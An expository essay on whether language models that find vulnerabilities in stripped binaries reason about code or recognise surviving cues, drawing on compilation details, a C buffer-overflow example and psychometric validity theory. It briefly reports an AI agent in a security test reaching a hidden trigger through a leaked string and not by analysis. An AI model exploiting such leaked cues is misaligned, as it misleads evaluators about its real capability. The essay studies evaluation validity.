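# Does Language-Model Vulnerability Detection in Stripped Binaries Survive a Change of Build? Recognition, Reasoning and Test Validity

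## What is left of a program in a stripped binary, and what does a new build change?

Vulnerability detection in stripped binaries is the search for security flaws in compiled programs without the source code or most of the names the programmers chose. Researchers now use large language models for this task. Some studies, such as *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026), recompile a program containing a known flaw with different settings and test the model again. A model that still succeeds may have reasoned about the flaw, or it may have recognised something else that survived recompilation.

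The task matters because much of the software that attackers target is available to outsiders only as machine code. In the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, 46.5% of entries come from vendors that release no source code (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*).

### From source code to a stripped binary

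A compiler turns source code, which people write, into machine code, which a processor runs. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) describes four stages in this process for a C program. Preprocessing pulls in shared definitions. Compilation proper produces assembly, a readable notation for processor instructions. An assembler converts the assembly into object code, and a linker joins the pieces into one executable or library. Each stage drops information that the processor does not need, so comments, types and most names disappear.

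Whoever compiles a program chooses the compiler (usually GCC or Clang on Linux and Microsoft's MSVC on Windows), its version, the optimisation level, and the target operating system and processor type. A *build* is one compilation with a fixed set of these choices.

Optimisation rewrites code to run faster or take less space. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* describes the compiler's numbered optimisation levels. At O0, the default, the compiler skips most optimisation, so compiling is quick and a programmer can halt the program between two statements and change a variable. O1 adds optimisations that take little compiling time. O2 adds nearly all those that do not trade size against speed, and O3 adds more, mostly heavier rewriting of loops. A correct program should behave the same at every level, although compilers sometimes create or remove a flaw.

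Ren, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference*, found that GCC and LLVM (the framework behind Clang) use less than 48% of their available optimization options even at O3. They also followed Mirai, a family of malware that takes over internet-connected devices, for a year, and up to 42% of the variants they collected were compiled with non-default settings. A test that runs from O0 to O3 therefore covers an ordinary project's release builds much better than the builds an adversary could make.

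A compiled program can also carry information for debugging. The symbol table holds the names and addresses of functions and global variables. Debugging information links the machine code to source lines, variable names and data structures. The program runs without either, and a *stripped binary* is a compiled program with both removed. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows the effect on code that appears to come from the MySQL database. Before stripping, a reader can tell roughly what the code does from names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`. Afterwards, the reader sees placeholders like `sub_FFB80`, which analysis tools generate from the function's address.

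To read such a file, an analyst starts with a disassembler, which translates machine code back into assembly. A *decompiler* goes further and produces C-like pseudocode. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how tools such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays usually work. The tool converts the instructions into an intermediate notation, traces how values and control move through it, then uses rules of thumb to guess where the original had loops, conditions and types. The result stays close to what the machine code does, but it tends to be cluttered, with odd jumps and fragmentary types. It matches the original source only by luck, since many different sources compile to the same instructions.

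### One flaw in two builds

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. Here is one in C:

```c
static unsigned char checksum(const unsigned char *p, unsigned n)
{
    unsigned char sum = 0;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += p[i];
    return sum;
}

int read_name(const unsigned char *msg, unsigned len)
{
    unsigned char name[64];
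    if (checksum(msg + 1, len) != msg[0]) {
        puts("bad name checksum");
        return -1;
    }
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);   /* nothing limits len to 64 */
    return save_name(name, len);
}
```

Suppose that `msg` arrives over a network and that the sender also supplies `len`, the length of the name. The function adds up the bytes of the name, compares the total with the first byte of the message, and prints an error if they differ. Otherwise it copies the name into a 64-byte buffer using the library function `memcpy`, which copies as many bytes as its caller specifies. If `len` is 200, the last 136 bytes overwrite whatever lies beyond the buffer, which may well include the address where the program continues after `read_name` finishes. An attacker who chooses those bytes can crash the program or, if no other protection stops this, take control of it. Adding the line `if (len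 > 64) return -1;` before the copy fixes the flaw.

Writing outside the bounds of a buffer is an old mistake and still a common one. It ranks fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that the classic buffer overflow is new to the list.

Now let GCC compile the code at O0, strip the result and open it in a decompiler. Simplified a little, the output would look like this:

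```
byte sub_401156(byte *param_1, uint param_2)
{
    local_9 = 0;
    for (local_10 = 0; local_10 < param_2; local_10 = local_10 + 1)
        local_9 = local_9 + param_1[local_10];
    return local_9;
}

int sub_401190(byte *param_1, uint param_2)
{
    byte local_58[64];
    if (sub_401156(param_1 + 1, param_2) != *param_1) {
        puts("bad name checksum");
        return -1;
    }
    memcpy(local_58, param_1 + 1, param_2);
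    return sub_4016f0(local_58, param_2);
}
```

Somebody who knows C can still follow it. The O3 build of the same source takes more effort:

```
int sub_4012c0(byte *param_1, uint param_2)
{
    byte auStack_48[64];
    bVar1 = 0;
    uVar2 = 0;
    if (15 < param_2) {
        do {
            /* add sixteen bytes in one step */
            uVar2 = uVar2 + 16;
        } while (uVar2 != (param_2 & 0xfffffff0));
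        /* combine the sixteen partial sums in bVar1 */
    }
    for (; uVar2 < param_2; uVar2 = uVar2 + 1)
        bVar1 = bVar1 + param_1[uVar2 + 1];

    if (bVar1 == *param_1) {
        memcpy(auStack_48, param_1 + 1, param_2);
        return sub_401a20(auStack_48, param_2);
    }
    puts("bad name checksum");
    return -1;
}
```

The helper `checksum` no longer exists as a function. GCC has copied its body into the function that called it, which is known as *inlining*, and has not output a separate copy because nothing else calls it. The loop now handles sixteen bytes per pass instead of one, and a second loop handles the remainder. The error branch has moved from the middle to the end, because compilers estimate which branch a program will rarely take and keep the likely path in a straight line. This move also changed the comparison from "not equal" to "equal".

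Register use has also changed, though pseudocode mostly hides it. Registers are small, fast storage locations inside the processor. At O0, GCC keeps each variable in memory and fetches it again for every statement, while at O3 the length and the running sum stay in registers. A Windows build from MSVC would differ again, because on 64-bit Intel-type processors Windows code passes a function's first argument in the register RCX, while Linux code passes it in RDI. The decompiler generated all the variable names, and it generates new ones when the layout changes.

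Much less stays the same than changes. Both builds call `puts` and `memcpy` by name, contain the text "bad name checksum" and set aside 64 bytes, and neither compares `param_2` with 64 before the copy. Only the unchecked copy makes the function vulnerable. The error message is also in both builds, but it would still be there after a programmer fixed the flaw.

Inlining can leave a binary with no separate copy of the vulnerable function. Jia, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?*, give an example from the Linux kernel, where the vulnerability CVE-2020-16593 is in the function `scm_send`. In the binary they examined, the compiler had inlined another function into `scm_send`, then inlined `scm_send` into its caller, `netlink_sendmsg`. A tool that searches that binary for a counterpart of `scm_send` finds none, and whoever grades the tool has to decide which function counts as the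 right answer. Across 88 projects, Jia and colleagues found that inlining affects 40% to 70% of functions on average.

Higher optimisation leaves fewer functions to test. Koller and Schmidt wrote 15 small C programs and compiled them at four optimisation levels. They could evaluate 220 functions at the lowest level and 132 at the highest. The remaining functions were generally the simpler ones, so comparing average scores between levels partly means comparing different functions.

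Liu and colleagues give a rough measure of how much a new build changes decompiled code. They compared builds of code for 100 CVEs using CodeBLEU, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that combines shared wording, syntax and data flow. Similarity averaged 0.53 to 0.69 between builds from the same compiler with different settings. It was 0.45 between GCC and Clang builds, and about 0.29 between Linux and Windows builds. The Linux–Windows figure also reflects a change of compiler, because every Windows build came from MSVC and no Linux build did.

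### Names and strings that survive stripping

Stripping removes the name `read_name` but leaves `memcpy` because `memcpy` belongs to the C library, a separate file, and the operating system has to find the function there by name when the program starts. An article on Oracle's blog about ELF, the standard format for binaries on Linux and Solaris, explains that such files usually have two symbol tables for this reason. The `strip` command can delete the full table, which linkers and debuggers use, but the smaller one has to stay because it holds the names that the program needs while it runs. MaskRay's *Linker symbol processing* (2021) describes the smaller table as two lists: the *imports*, which the file takes from elsewhere, and the *exports*, which it provides to other files.

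Ordinary stripping leaves the names of a shared library's exported functions in place, because other programs call those functions by name. If `read_name` were part of a library's public interface, a stripped copy would still contain that name next to the function's address. A benchmark meant to withhold function names therefore has to hide the exported ones separately, by renaming them or by making the analysis tool show placeholders. All the binaries in Liu and colleagues' collection are libraries. They tell their models to expect placeholder names like `sub_401234` for internal functions, but they do not explain in the paper how they dealt with exports. Any leak would also vary between builds, since compilers on Linux normally export every function that the programmer has not marked as private, whereas MSVC exports only functions marked for export.

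The same documentation rates what remains after stripping by how stable it is across builds. Imported names and text strings rate "high", the pattern of which function calls which rates "moderate", decompiled variable names rate "low", and addresses do not carry over at all. These ratings are advice to the models and come without measurements, but they seem about right, with exceptions. A statically linked program contains a copy of the library code, so it usually needs no import table, and `memcpy` becomes another unnamed function. GCC also replaces some calls to standard string functions such as `strlen` and `strcpy` with faster alternatives at O2 and O3. Strings can also disappear, for example when a release build omits debugging messages.

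A string can help a model more than all the code around it. An early build of Spence and colleagues' test programs still contained, as readable text, the internal name of a hidden behaviour that the model was supposed to uncover by analysis. An AI agent searched the strings and went straight to the trigger. Spence and colleagues then removed the text and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

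### Three tasks that share the name "detection"

How much such a string helps depends on what the model has to do, and researchers use "detection" for several different jobs.

In one of them, the model classifies a single function as vulnerable or not. The informative comparison for `read_name` is with its *patched twin*, the same function with the length check added. Both versions contain the error message and call `memcpy`, so the model can't use either feature to tell them apart and has to detect whether the check is present.

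Finding an unknown flaw means searching a whole binary, possibly thousands of functions, without being told what to look for. For this task, Liu and colleagues tell the model that it has no prior knowledge of the vulnerability and ask it for five candidate functions, ranked by suspicion. A call to `memcpy` narrows the search somewhat. The string "Bad name checksum" helps little unless the model recognises the program from it and remembers a published report of the flaw.

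To locate a flaw that has already been described, Liu and colleagues have one language model read the CVE entry and the patch and write search instructions, which a second model then carries out on the stripped binary. For `read_name`, the instructions might begin with the function that refers to "bad name checksum", go on to the call to `memcpy`, and end with the missing comparison. If only one function in the binary refers to that message, the second model can find the function in the first step at both O0 and O3, and get full marks without examining the call to `memcpy`. Liu and colleagues prompt it to follow the instructions faithfully and not to add its own vulnerability analysis.

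## When does a test score show reasoning and not recognition?

A model that finds `read_name` by searching for its error message gets the same mark as one that identifies the missing length check. Designers of school exams and intelligence tests have long faced this problem. In psychometrics, the theory of how to build tests and interpret their scores, the ability that a test should measure is called the *construct*. Here the construct is roughly the ability to reason about flaws in compiled code, and a model may score well without having much of it.

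### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Much current thinking about validity goes back to a framework that the psychologist Samuel Messick published in a 1989 book chapter. The testing field adopted it as a standard in 1999 and again in 2014, according to *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016).

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) states the same view more briefly. Messick treats validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores and the actions based on them. A test has no validity apart from those interpretations and actions. Suppose a model names the right function in 80 of 100 stripped libraries. That result may be good evidence that the model finds the vulnerable function in most libraries of this kind, but it is very little evidence that the model reasons about memory errors in machine code.

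An interpretation of a test score can fail because the test is too narrow, a problem Messick calls *construct under-representation*. A benchmark containing only unchecked copies like the one in `read_name` would leave out most of what a security auditor looks for, such as memory that a program uses after releasing it, or a missing permission check.

A test can also fail because scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which Messick calls *construct-irrelevant variance*. This can raise or lower scores. Irrelevant difficulty lowers them. A history exam written in difficult prose, for example, understates what poor readers know about history. Similarly, a model might identify the missing check but lose the mark because it returned the function's address in the wrong format. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, through stray clues or material that some test takers already know. One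 of Messick's examples is a sight-reading test in music that uses a piece some performers have practised. Those performers may be excellent sight-readers, but their performance isn't evidence of it. In much the same way, if a model has read the CVE entry for a flaw, identifying that flaw isn't evidence that it can reason about the code.

Clues and familiar material help some test takers more than others, so they also distort comparisons. A model whose training data ends after the flaw became public may score higher than an equally skilled model whose data ends before.

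Messick admits that it is "tricky and contentious" to decide what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American teaching standards count it as part of a broader construct called mathematical power. Optimised code raises the same question. If the construct is finding flaws in software as vendors ship it, coping with O3 code is part of the skill, but if it is understanding buffer overflows, O3 code is an obstacle, like the difficult prose in the history exam. Researchers therefore have to decide which construct they claim to measure before they can interpret a drop in scores from O0 to O3.

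A researcher who follows Messick would call a score evidence of reasoning only after gathering several kinds of evidence consistent with that interpretation and showing that other explanations, most obviously recognition, are implausible.

### Kane's chain and Borsboom's cause

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the literature explained how to collect many kinds of evidence but gave much less help in choosing the kind that a particular case needs. Kane's remedy is to write out every step from the test taker's performance to the final claim, and then to look for evidence at each step, starting with the shakiest. Cook and Hatala describe the four inferences that Kane usually lists. Applied to a binary benchmark, they look like this:

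- *Scoring* goes from what the model did to a mark. This step is in doubt for an inlined function such as `scm_send`.
- *Generalisation* goes from the marks on these binaries to the score the model would get on other binaries of the same sort. It depends on how the researchers sampled programs, flaws and builds.
- *Extrapolation* goes from the test to real work, such as searching new firmware for unknown flaws.
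- *Decision* goes from expected performance to an action, for example letting a company ship software after a model has audited it and no person has.

Tests across builds are mainly evidence that a model's detection generalises. If a model finds a flaw in eleven builds, it will probably find it in a twelfth from the same range of compilers and settings.

Extrapolation from test scores to real-world performance gets too little attention, for example in medicine. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Alaa and colleagues propose checking the extrapolation directly, by matching exam cases with the records of similar real patients and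 seeing whether accuracy on the exam predicts accuracy on the patients. The equivalent check for binaries would be whether benchmark scores predict how many confirmed flaws a model later finds in unaudited software.

None of the four inferences is about reasoning. Kane did not mean the list to be complete. *The interpretation-use argument* quotes him as calling the inferences "examples and not ... a checklist", and *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* reports that he uses five where a score stands for a theoretical construct. A claim about reasoning needs its own inference, from "the model scores well" to "the model scores well because it works out what the code does". Researchers who don't need that claim can leave the inference out. A company that only wants to find published flaws in its products may not care how a model locates them, but one looking for unknown flaws has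 to care, because there will be no published report for the model to remember.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this apparatus. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), gives a longer version of the argument. Borsboom accuses Messick of confusing validity, a property of a test, with validation, the work of finding out whether a test has that property. A claim is either true or false, even though the evidence for it can be strong or weak.

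Borsboom also argues that correlation can't establish what a test measures. The loudness of thunder probably correlates almost perfectly with the brightness of the lightning, but a microphone recording the thunder does not measure light. A badly designed benchmark could have the same problem. If every vulnerable function contained a distinctive message and no other function did, a simple text search would produce the same scores as a careful analyst.

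On the causal view, to call a score evidence of reasoning, a researcher needs at least a hypothesis about how a flaw in the code leads, step by step, to the right answer. Borsboom writes that "no table of correlations, no matter how big," can replace knowledge of that process.

The causal view also allows a test to be valid when something other than the trait being measured affects the score. Borsboom gives the example of judging the genetic quality of grass seed by the height of the grass. The method is valid because better seed grows taller. If a gardener then mows half the lawn, the height also depends on the mowing, but the method remains valid because the seed still affects the height. Borsboom would call the result biased, meaning that the test measures seed quality less well but still measures it. Likewise, a benchmark full of revealing error messages could be a valid test of reasoning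 if better reasoning raised the score at all. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, takes the opposite position, that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none".

Messick's usage seems more practical for judging a benchmark. Borsboom would count a test as valid even if reasoning accounted for only one point in a hundred, and few people would want to rely on such a test. But Borsboom's example suggests a useful way to design an experiment. Many things can affect a score, so the researcher has to vary only the one of interest and hold the others constant or block their effects. Recompiling a program changes many of its features at once but leaves the flaw in place.

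### Evidence of how the model reached its answer

Both camps value evidence from *response processes*, which are what test takers do to arrive at their answers. Cook and Hatala quote a standard definition of this evidence as "the fit between the construct and the detailed nature of performance". Messick thinks direct study of these processes may be the most illuminating evidence of all. He writes that researchers can ask people to think aloud, record their eye movements, time each part of a task, or build a computer model of the steps.

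Language models that work as agents leave a record of every search they run and every function they open, which is in some ways better than any record available from a human test taker. Spence and colleagues' agent searched the strings of a test program and went straight to the hidden trigger. Its answer was correct, but the record showed that the agent had not reached it by analysis. The same answer would have been much better evidence of reasoning if the agent had opened the function, listed its callers and traced the length back to the network message.

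A model's own explanation is weaker evidence. Suppose a model finds `read_name` through the error message and is then asked why the function is vulnerable. With the function in front of it, the model can describe the unchecked copy accurately, even if it did not use the copy to find the function. The explanation would be good evidence that the model can recognise the flaw when looking at it, but not evidence of how it found the function. The record is also incomplete, because it contains the text a model received and produced but does not show which parts of a long decompiled function influenced the output.

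*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, connects Borsboom's condition to response processes. Lin argues that a score is meaningful only if the test responds to variations in the attribute, a link researchers have traditionally investigated by studying response processes. Lin also warns that researchers cannot apply an interpretation of people's scores to models, because changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. For example, when a language model finds an obscure flaw in an unfamiliar binary, one of the first explanations researchers must consider is that it memorised the CVE database, which nobody would first suspect of a human analyst.

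### Four kinds of information

Interpreting a record or designing an experiment requires a list of the information the model might be using. For binaries, it helps to separate this information into four kinds.

A *build-specific cue* helps to find the answer in one build and changes or disappears in others. Someone who had learned to look for "the function that calls the checksum helper" would find `read_name` at O0 but not at O3, where GCC has inlined the helper. The function's address and the position of the error branch are also build-specific cues.

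A *build-stable cue* survives recompilation and helps find the function without showing that it is flawed. The message "bad name checksum" is the clearest example. The call to `puts` is a weaker cue because many functions print something.

*Flaw evidence* is the part of the code that makes it vulnerable. In `read_name`, it is the combination of a fixed-size buffer, a length the sender chooses and a copy with no check before it. The call to `memcpy` on its own is only another build-stable cue. The evidence can also extend beyond the function, because the same code would be harmless if every caller had already rejected names longer than 64 bytes.

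*Memory* of the program or its CVE differs from the other three because it is in the model, not the binary. If `read_name` belonged to a well-known open-source project, a model might have seen its source code, the CVE entry and the patch during training, and the error message could lead it to recall them. So a cue that only narrows the search for one model can give another the whole answer.

Comparing three versions of the function makes the differences easier to see.

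| What the model could use | O0 build | O3 build | Patched twin at O0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checksum helper (build-specific cue) | present | gone | present |
| Error message (build-stable cue) | present | present | present |
| Copy with no limit on its length (flaw evidence) | present | present | absent |
| Memory of the CVE | usable | usable | usable, but misleading |

A model that relied on the checksum helper would do well at O0 and fail at O3, so recompiling would reveal that reliance. A model that relied on the message, on memory or on the flaw itself would succeed in both builds. Only the patched twin separates reliance on the flaw from reliance on the message or memory, because the flaw is gone but the message and memory still point to the function. A model that remembers the patch as well as the flaw could get the twin right, but it would have to check the code for the new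 line, which is at least some analysis.

The O3 build also contains a misleading comparison. The line `if (15 < param_2)` comes before the copy and compares the length with a constant. It only decides whether the program adds up the bytes sixteen at a time, and the copy goes ahead in either case, but it looks a little like a length check. A model that treats any comparison before a `memcpy` as protection would get the O0 build right and the O3 build wrong. This failure would reflect how the model handles evidence of a flaw and would not involve a build-specific cue.

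A failure at O3 could come from a lost cue, a shallow rule about length checks, or difficulty reading the code, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Counterfactual tasks

Researchers had a similar argument about language models in general a few years earlier. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took tasks that models did well and changed the rules. In its notation, a task is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a set of assumptions *w*, and the experiments changed *w* while keeping *f* and *x* the same. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, although the procedure of adding digits and carrying is the same. A model with a general procedure for addition should manage both, while a model that mostly recalls familiar sums should do much worse in base 9.

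There were 11 tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16;
- predicting what programs output, in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 and not from 0;
- writing programs for that version;
- finding the subject and verb in English sentences with a changed word order;
- drawing logical conclusions from premises that contradict common sense;
- locating objects on a map with swapped or rotated directions;
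- writing code that draws objects upside down or on their side;
- fingering chords on guitars and ukuleles with altered tuning;
- naming the notes of famous melodies in another key;
- judging whether chess openings are legal after knights and bishops have changed places;
- completing sets in the card game SET under an altered rule.

A model could fail because it had not understood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question to each task. In the arithmetic task, they asked for the next whole number after a given one in base 9.

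"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of PaLM-2, all from 2023, on familiar tasks with changed rules, such as arithmetic in bases other than 10. The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently worse than under the familiar ones, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed easy checks of whether it understood the changed rule, so misunderstanding the rule does not explain its lower scores. Arithmetic scores were higher in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it.

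These models are long out of date, and their scores don't show what current models can do, but Wu and colleagues' interpretation of the results has held up better. Across tasks, models that did well under familiar rules also tended to do well under changed ones, which suggested to them that some of the skill was general. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can occur together in the same model.

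Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the changed tasks may be harder than the originals. Musicians, for example, often recall a melody in its usual key and then shift each note, which adds a step. A lower score could come from that extra step. A high score could also reflect recognition, since nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how often the "unfamiliar" versions appear in the training data.

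Recompilation differs from this design because it leaves the right answer unchanged. A model that repeats a memorized "89" is wrong once Wu and colleagues change the base, but a model that repeats "this is the function with the buffer overflow" is still right after researchers recompile `read_name`. The patched twin is closer to the base-9 test, because the code hardly changes and the right answer flips. Recompilation tests whether the model can still find the flaw when the code around it looks different. An easy control question would be useful here too, such as how large the buffer in the O3 build is. If a model gets that wrong, its failure to report the overflow has little to do with recognition.

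Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, object to how others had used the method. They were answering two commentaries, one by Hodel and West and one by Lewis and Mitchell, on their own earlier work, not Wu and colleagues directly. The critics had given models puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, in which the model sees one string of letters changed into another and must change a third string by the same rule. Models did badly, and the critics took this as a sign that the models' success with the normal alphabet depended on similarity to the training data.

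Webb and colleagues suspected a more mundane cause. Solving the puzzles requires working out each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, and language models of the time were poor at counting. So the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to look up letter positions. Its results were then statistically indistinguishable from people's (99 participants on the easier puzzles and 97 on the harder ones), while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

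The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which may account for some of the improvement. They also reran the version with code whenever it gave no answer, until it gave one, and tested it on only 120 puzzles, against 600 for the other version.

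Their general point still holds. A model can fail a task because it lacks a supporting skill rather than the skill under study. Analyzing an O3 build takes a lot of bookkeeping, such as following a length through two loops and a reversed comparison. A model that fails at this without tools might succeed with a debugger, just as GPT-4 did when given a way to count.

Later work has made failures even harder to interpret. Lin cites a 2025 study by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' apparent moral preferences. Other studies in Lin's review found that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A change in reasoning ability is not a plausible explanation for such swings. A new build changes the model's input far more than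 an extra space does, so sensitivity to form may account for part of any drop in accuracy. Researchers could estimate how much by presenting the same build several times with different placeholder names and comparing the resulting variation in accuracy with the variation between builds.

Lin also considers it a threat to validity when training data contains test items or close paraphrases of them, because models may then respond by recognition. Unlike sensitivity to form, this threat raises scores. A new build may not remove it.

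### Recognition as part of expertise

An expert uses both reasoning and recognition, and it would be odd to call the recognition cheating. An experienced reverse engineer would probably recognise the byte-adding loop in the O0 build as a checksum without tracing a single pass through it. They would also become suspicious on seeing a `memcpy` into a small stack buffer, before knowing anything else about the function.

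Webb and colleagues describe similarity as central to human reasoning, and note that how well people reason by analogy in a field varies greatly with their expertise in it. If people reason partly by seeing that a new case resembles an old one, a test that penalized every use of resemblance would exclude some of the skill it was meant to measure. Messick would advise comparing how novices and experts solve the same problems. For binaries, that would mean watching analysts work and recording which features they rely on and how often closer inspection confirms their first impressions.

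Recognising a flaw pattern is different from recognising a particular program, though. "An outside length goes into a copy with a fixed-size buffer" is a pattern made of flaw evidence, and it applies to thousands of programs, including ones that nobody has examined yet. The message "Bad name checksum" identifies one program. An analyst who recognises it learns a fact about `read_name` that won't help with the next binary. The construct should arguably include recognition of flaw patterns but not of particular programs, at least where the claim is about finding unknown flaws.

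Searching for a distinctive string is competent work when the task is to locate a flaw that has already been described. Liu and colleagues' search instructions can include such strings, and an analyst working from a CVE entry would search for them too. But the resulting score should not be taken as evidence that the model understood the overflow.

Patterns of flaw evidence also have limits, as the line `if (15 < param_2)` illustrates. An analyst who sees a comparison ahead of the copy may at first think the copy is safe, then read on and notice that both branches lead to `memcpy`. That second look is what most people mean by reasoning. A workable test of it, in keeping with Borsboom's causal condition, is whether a model's answer changes when only the flaw is removed and stays the same when everything except the flaw changes. A sophisticated pattern-matcher could pass a few such comparisons,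 but the more varied they are, the less its method would differ in practice from working out what the code does.

### How often benchmark authors check validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with these questions. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for those about benchmarks, then used a language model and, after it, 29 expert reviewers to narrow the results to 445. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, most of them from the later years.

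Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest readers often can't tell whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some of the reviewers' judgments were difficult, and in 46 papers that were assessed twice, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

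The review did not cover security conferences, where researchers publish many of the benchmarks for vulnerability detection, so these percentages may not apply to those benchmarks, though its advice does. Bean and colleagues recommend testing supporting skills separately, so that a failure in one isn't mistaken for a failure in the ability being measured. They suggest starting with what an ability excludes when researchers can't agree on how to define it, and their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

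## How do test makers find and remove cues that give answers away?

A test maker who has clearly defined an ability still has to check whether people can earn marks without using it. The simplest check is to remove the material a question is about and see who can still answer it. Researchers have done this with reading tests since the 1930s, according to *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension Component* (Liang, 2019).

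### Withholding the passage

A reading test gives students a passage and several questions about it. If the questions measure understanding of the passage, students who never see it should do no better than guessing, which would get 20% of five-option questions right.

People who answer reading-test questions without seeing the passages usually do better than guessing. In the largest study that Liang describes, from 1973–74, Tuinman gave five standard reading tests to 9,451 American schoolchildren, with and without the passages. The children without passages averaged between 32% and 50% correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

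In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran the check on the exam that many American universities use for admission, testing 197 college students in two experiments. Liang describes a comparison of 61 undergraduates in three groups: one had the passages, one had 15 minutes of coaching but no passages, and one had neither. All three groups scored well above chance. The coaching made no significant difference, which the researchers said was because it was so short.

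Students with high verbal SAT scores tended to do well even without the passages, and questions that ordinary candidates found hard were also harder for students who had no passage. Katz and colleagues concluded that the scores depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

Katz and Lautenschlager repeated the experiment in 1994 with the old SAT and its replacement, the SAT-I. FairTest, which campaigns against heavy reliance on such tests, reports in its *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) that students without passages got 36% of the old questions right and 43% of the new ones. If students either work out an answer or guess at random among five options, these scores correspond to working out 20% and about 29% of the answers. Katz, Johnson and Pohl (1999), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than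 60% of the new test's questions to be flawed in this way.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they answered questions without the passage. The most common tactics, which also worked best, were choosing answers that fitted the other questions and reconstructing the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, similarly found that students guessed more answers correctly when a passage had more questions.

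Katz's group had looked for the same effect in 1991 by shuffling the questions so that those about one passage were no longer together. Scores did not fall significantly and stayed above chance. The researchers suggested that students and question writers share much cultural knowledge. Another explanation is that the right answer often sounds more plausible. Sorrells and Britton report in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* that in later work by Katz and Lautenschlager, students without the passage preferred the right option to the wrong ones on more than 60% of questions.

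Some of this may be relevant to reading. Someone who can reconstruct the theme of a passage from eight questions about it is probably a good reader. Picking the option that sounds most like an exam answer is harder to defend as a reading skill.

The comparison also needs well-matched groups. Education Week (1994) reports that Powers and Wilson compared 350 students who didn't see the passages to 10,000 who had taken the test normally, and found gaps of up to 21 percentage points on some questions. They had chosen verbally able students for the smaller group, so the comparison may understate how much the passages helped.

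To compare individual questions, Tuinman proposed a passage dependence index:

```
PDI = 1 − (share right without the passage / share right with it)
```

If 36% of students answer a question correctly without the passage and 72% with it, the index is 0.5. Guessing keeps the index below 1 even for a perfect question. For example, if 20% of students guess the answer to a five-option question without the passage and all of them answer correctly with it, the index is 0.8.

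Withholding the passage can also miss a cue that depends on it. If only the right option repeats an unusual phrase from the passage, a student can match the phrase without understanding it. Students who aren't shown the passage can't do this, so the question looks sound.

The method also does not show what students do when they have the passage in front of them. Freedle and Kostin made this objection to Katz's group in 1994. Sorrells and Britton summarise it as the view that students could answer many questions without reading but are unlikely to do so in a real exam. Other evidence is therefore needed to find out which students use the shortcut that the experiment reveals.

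### Editing out clues in the wording

Some shortcuts are visible on the page. Here is a question about an invented garden tool:

> A gardener's trellick is an
>
> (a) tool for cutting hedges.
>
> (b) basket for carrying fruit.
>
> (c) upright frame that supports a climbing plant until its own stem is strong enough.
>
> (d) bag for storing bulbs.

Most people would choose (c) without knowing what a trellick is, because it is the only option that fits after "an" and is by far the longest. Right answers are often the longest because the writer has taken care to make them strictly true.

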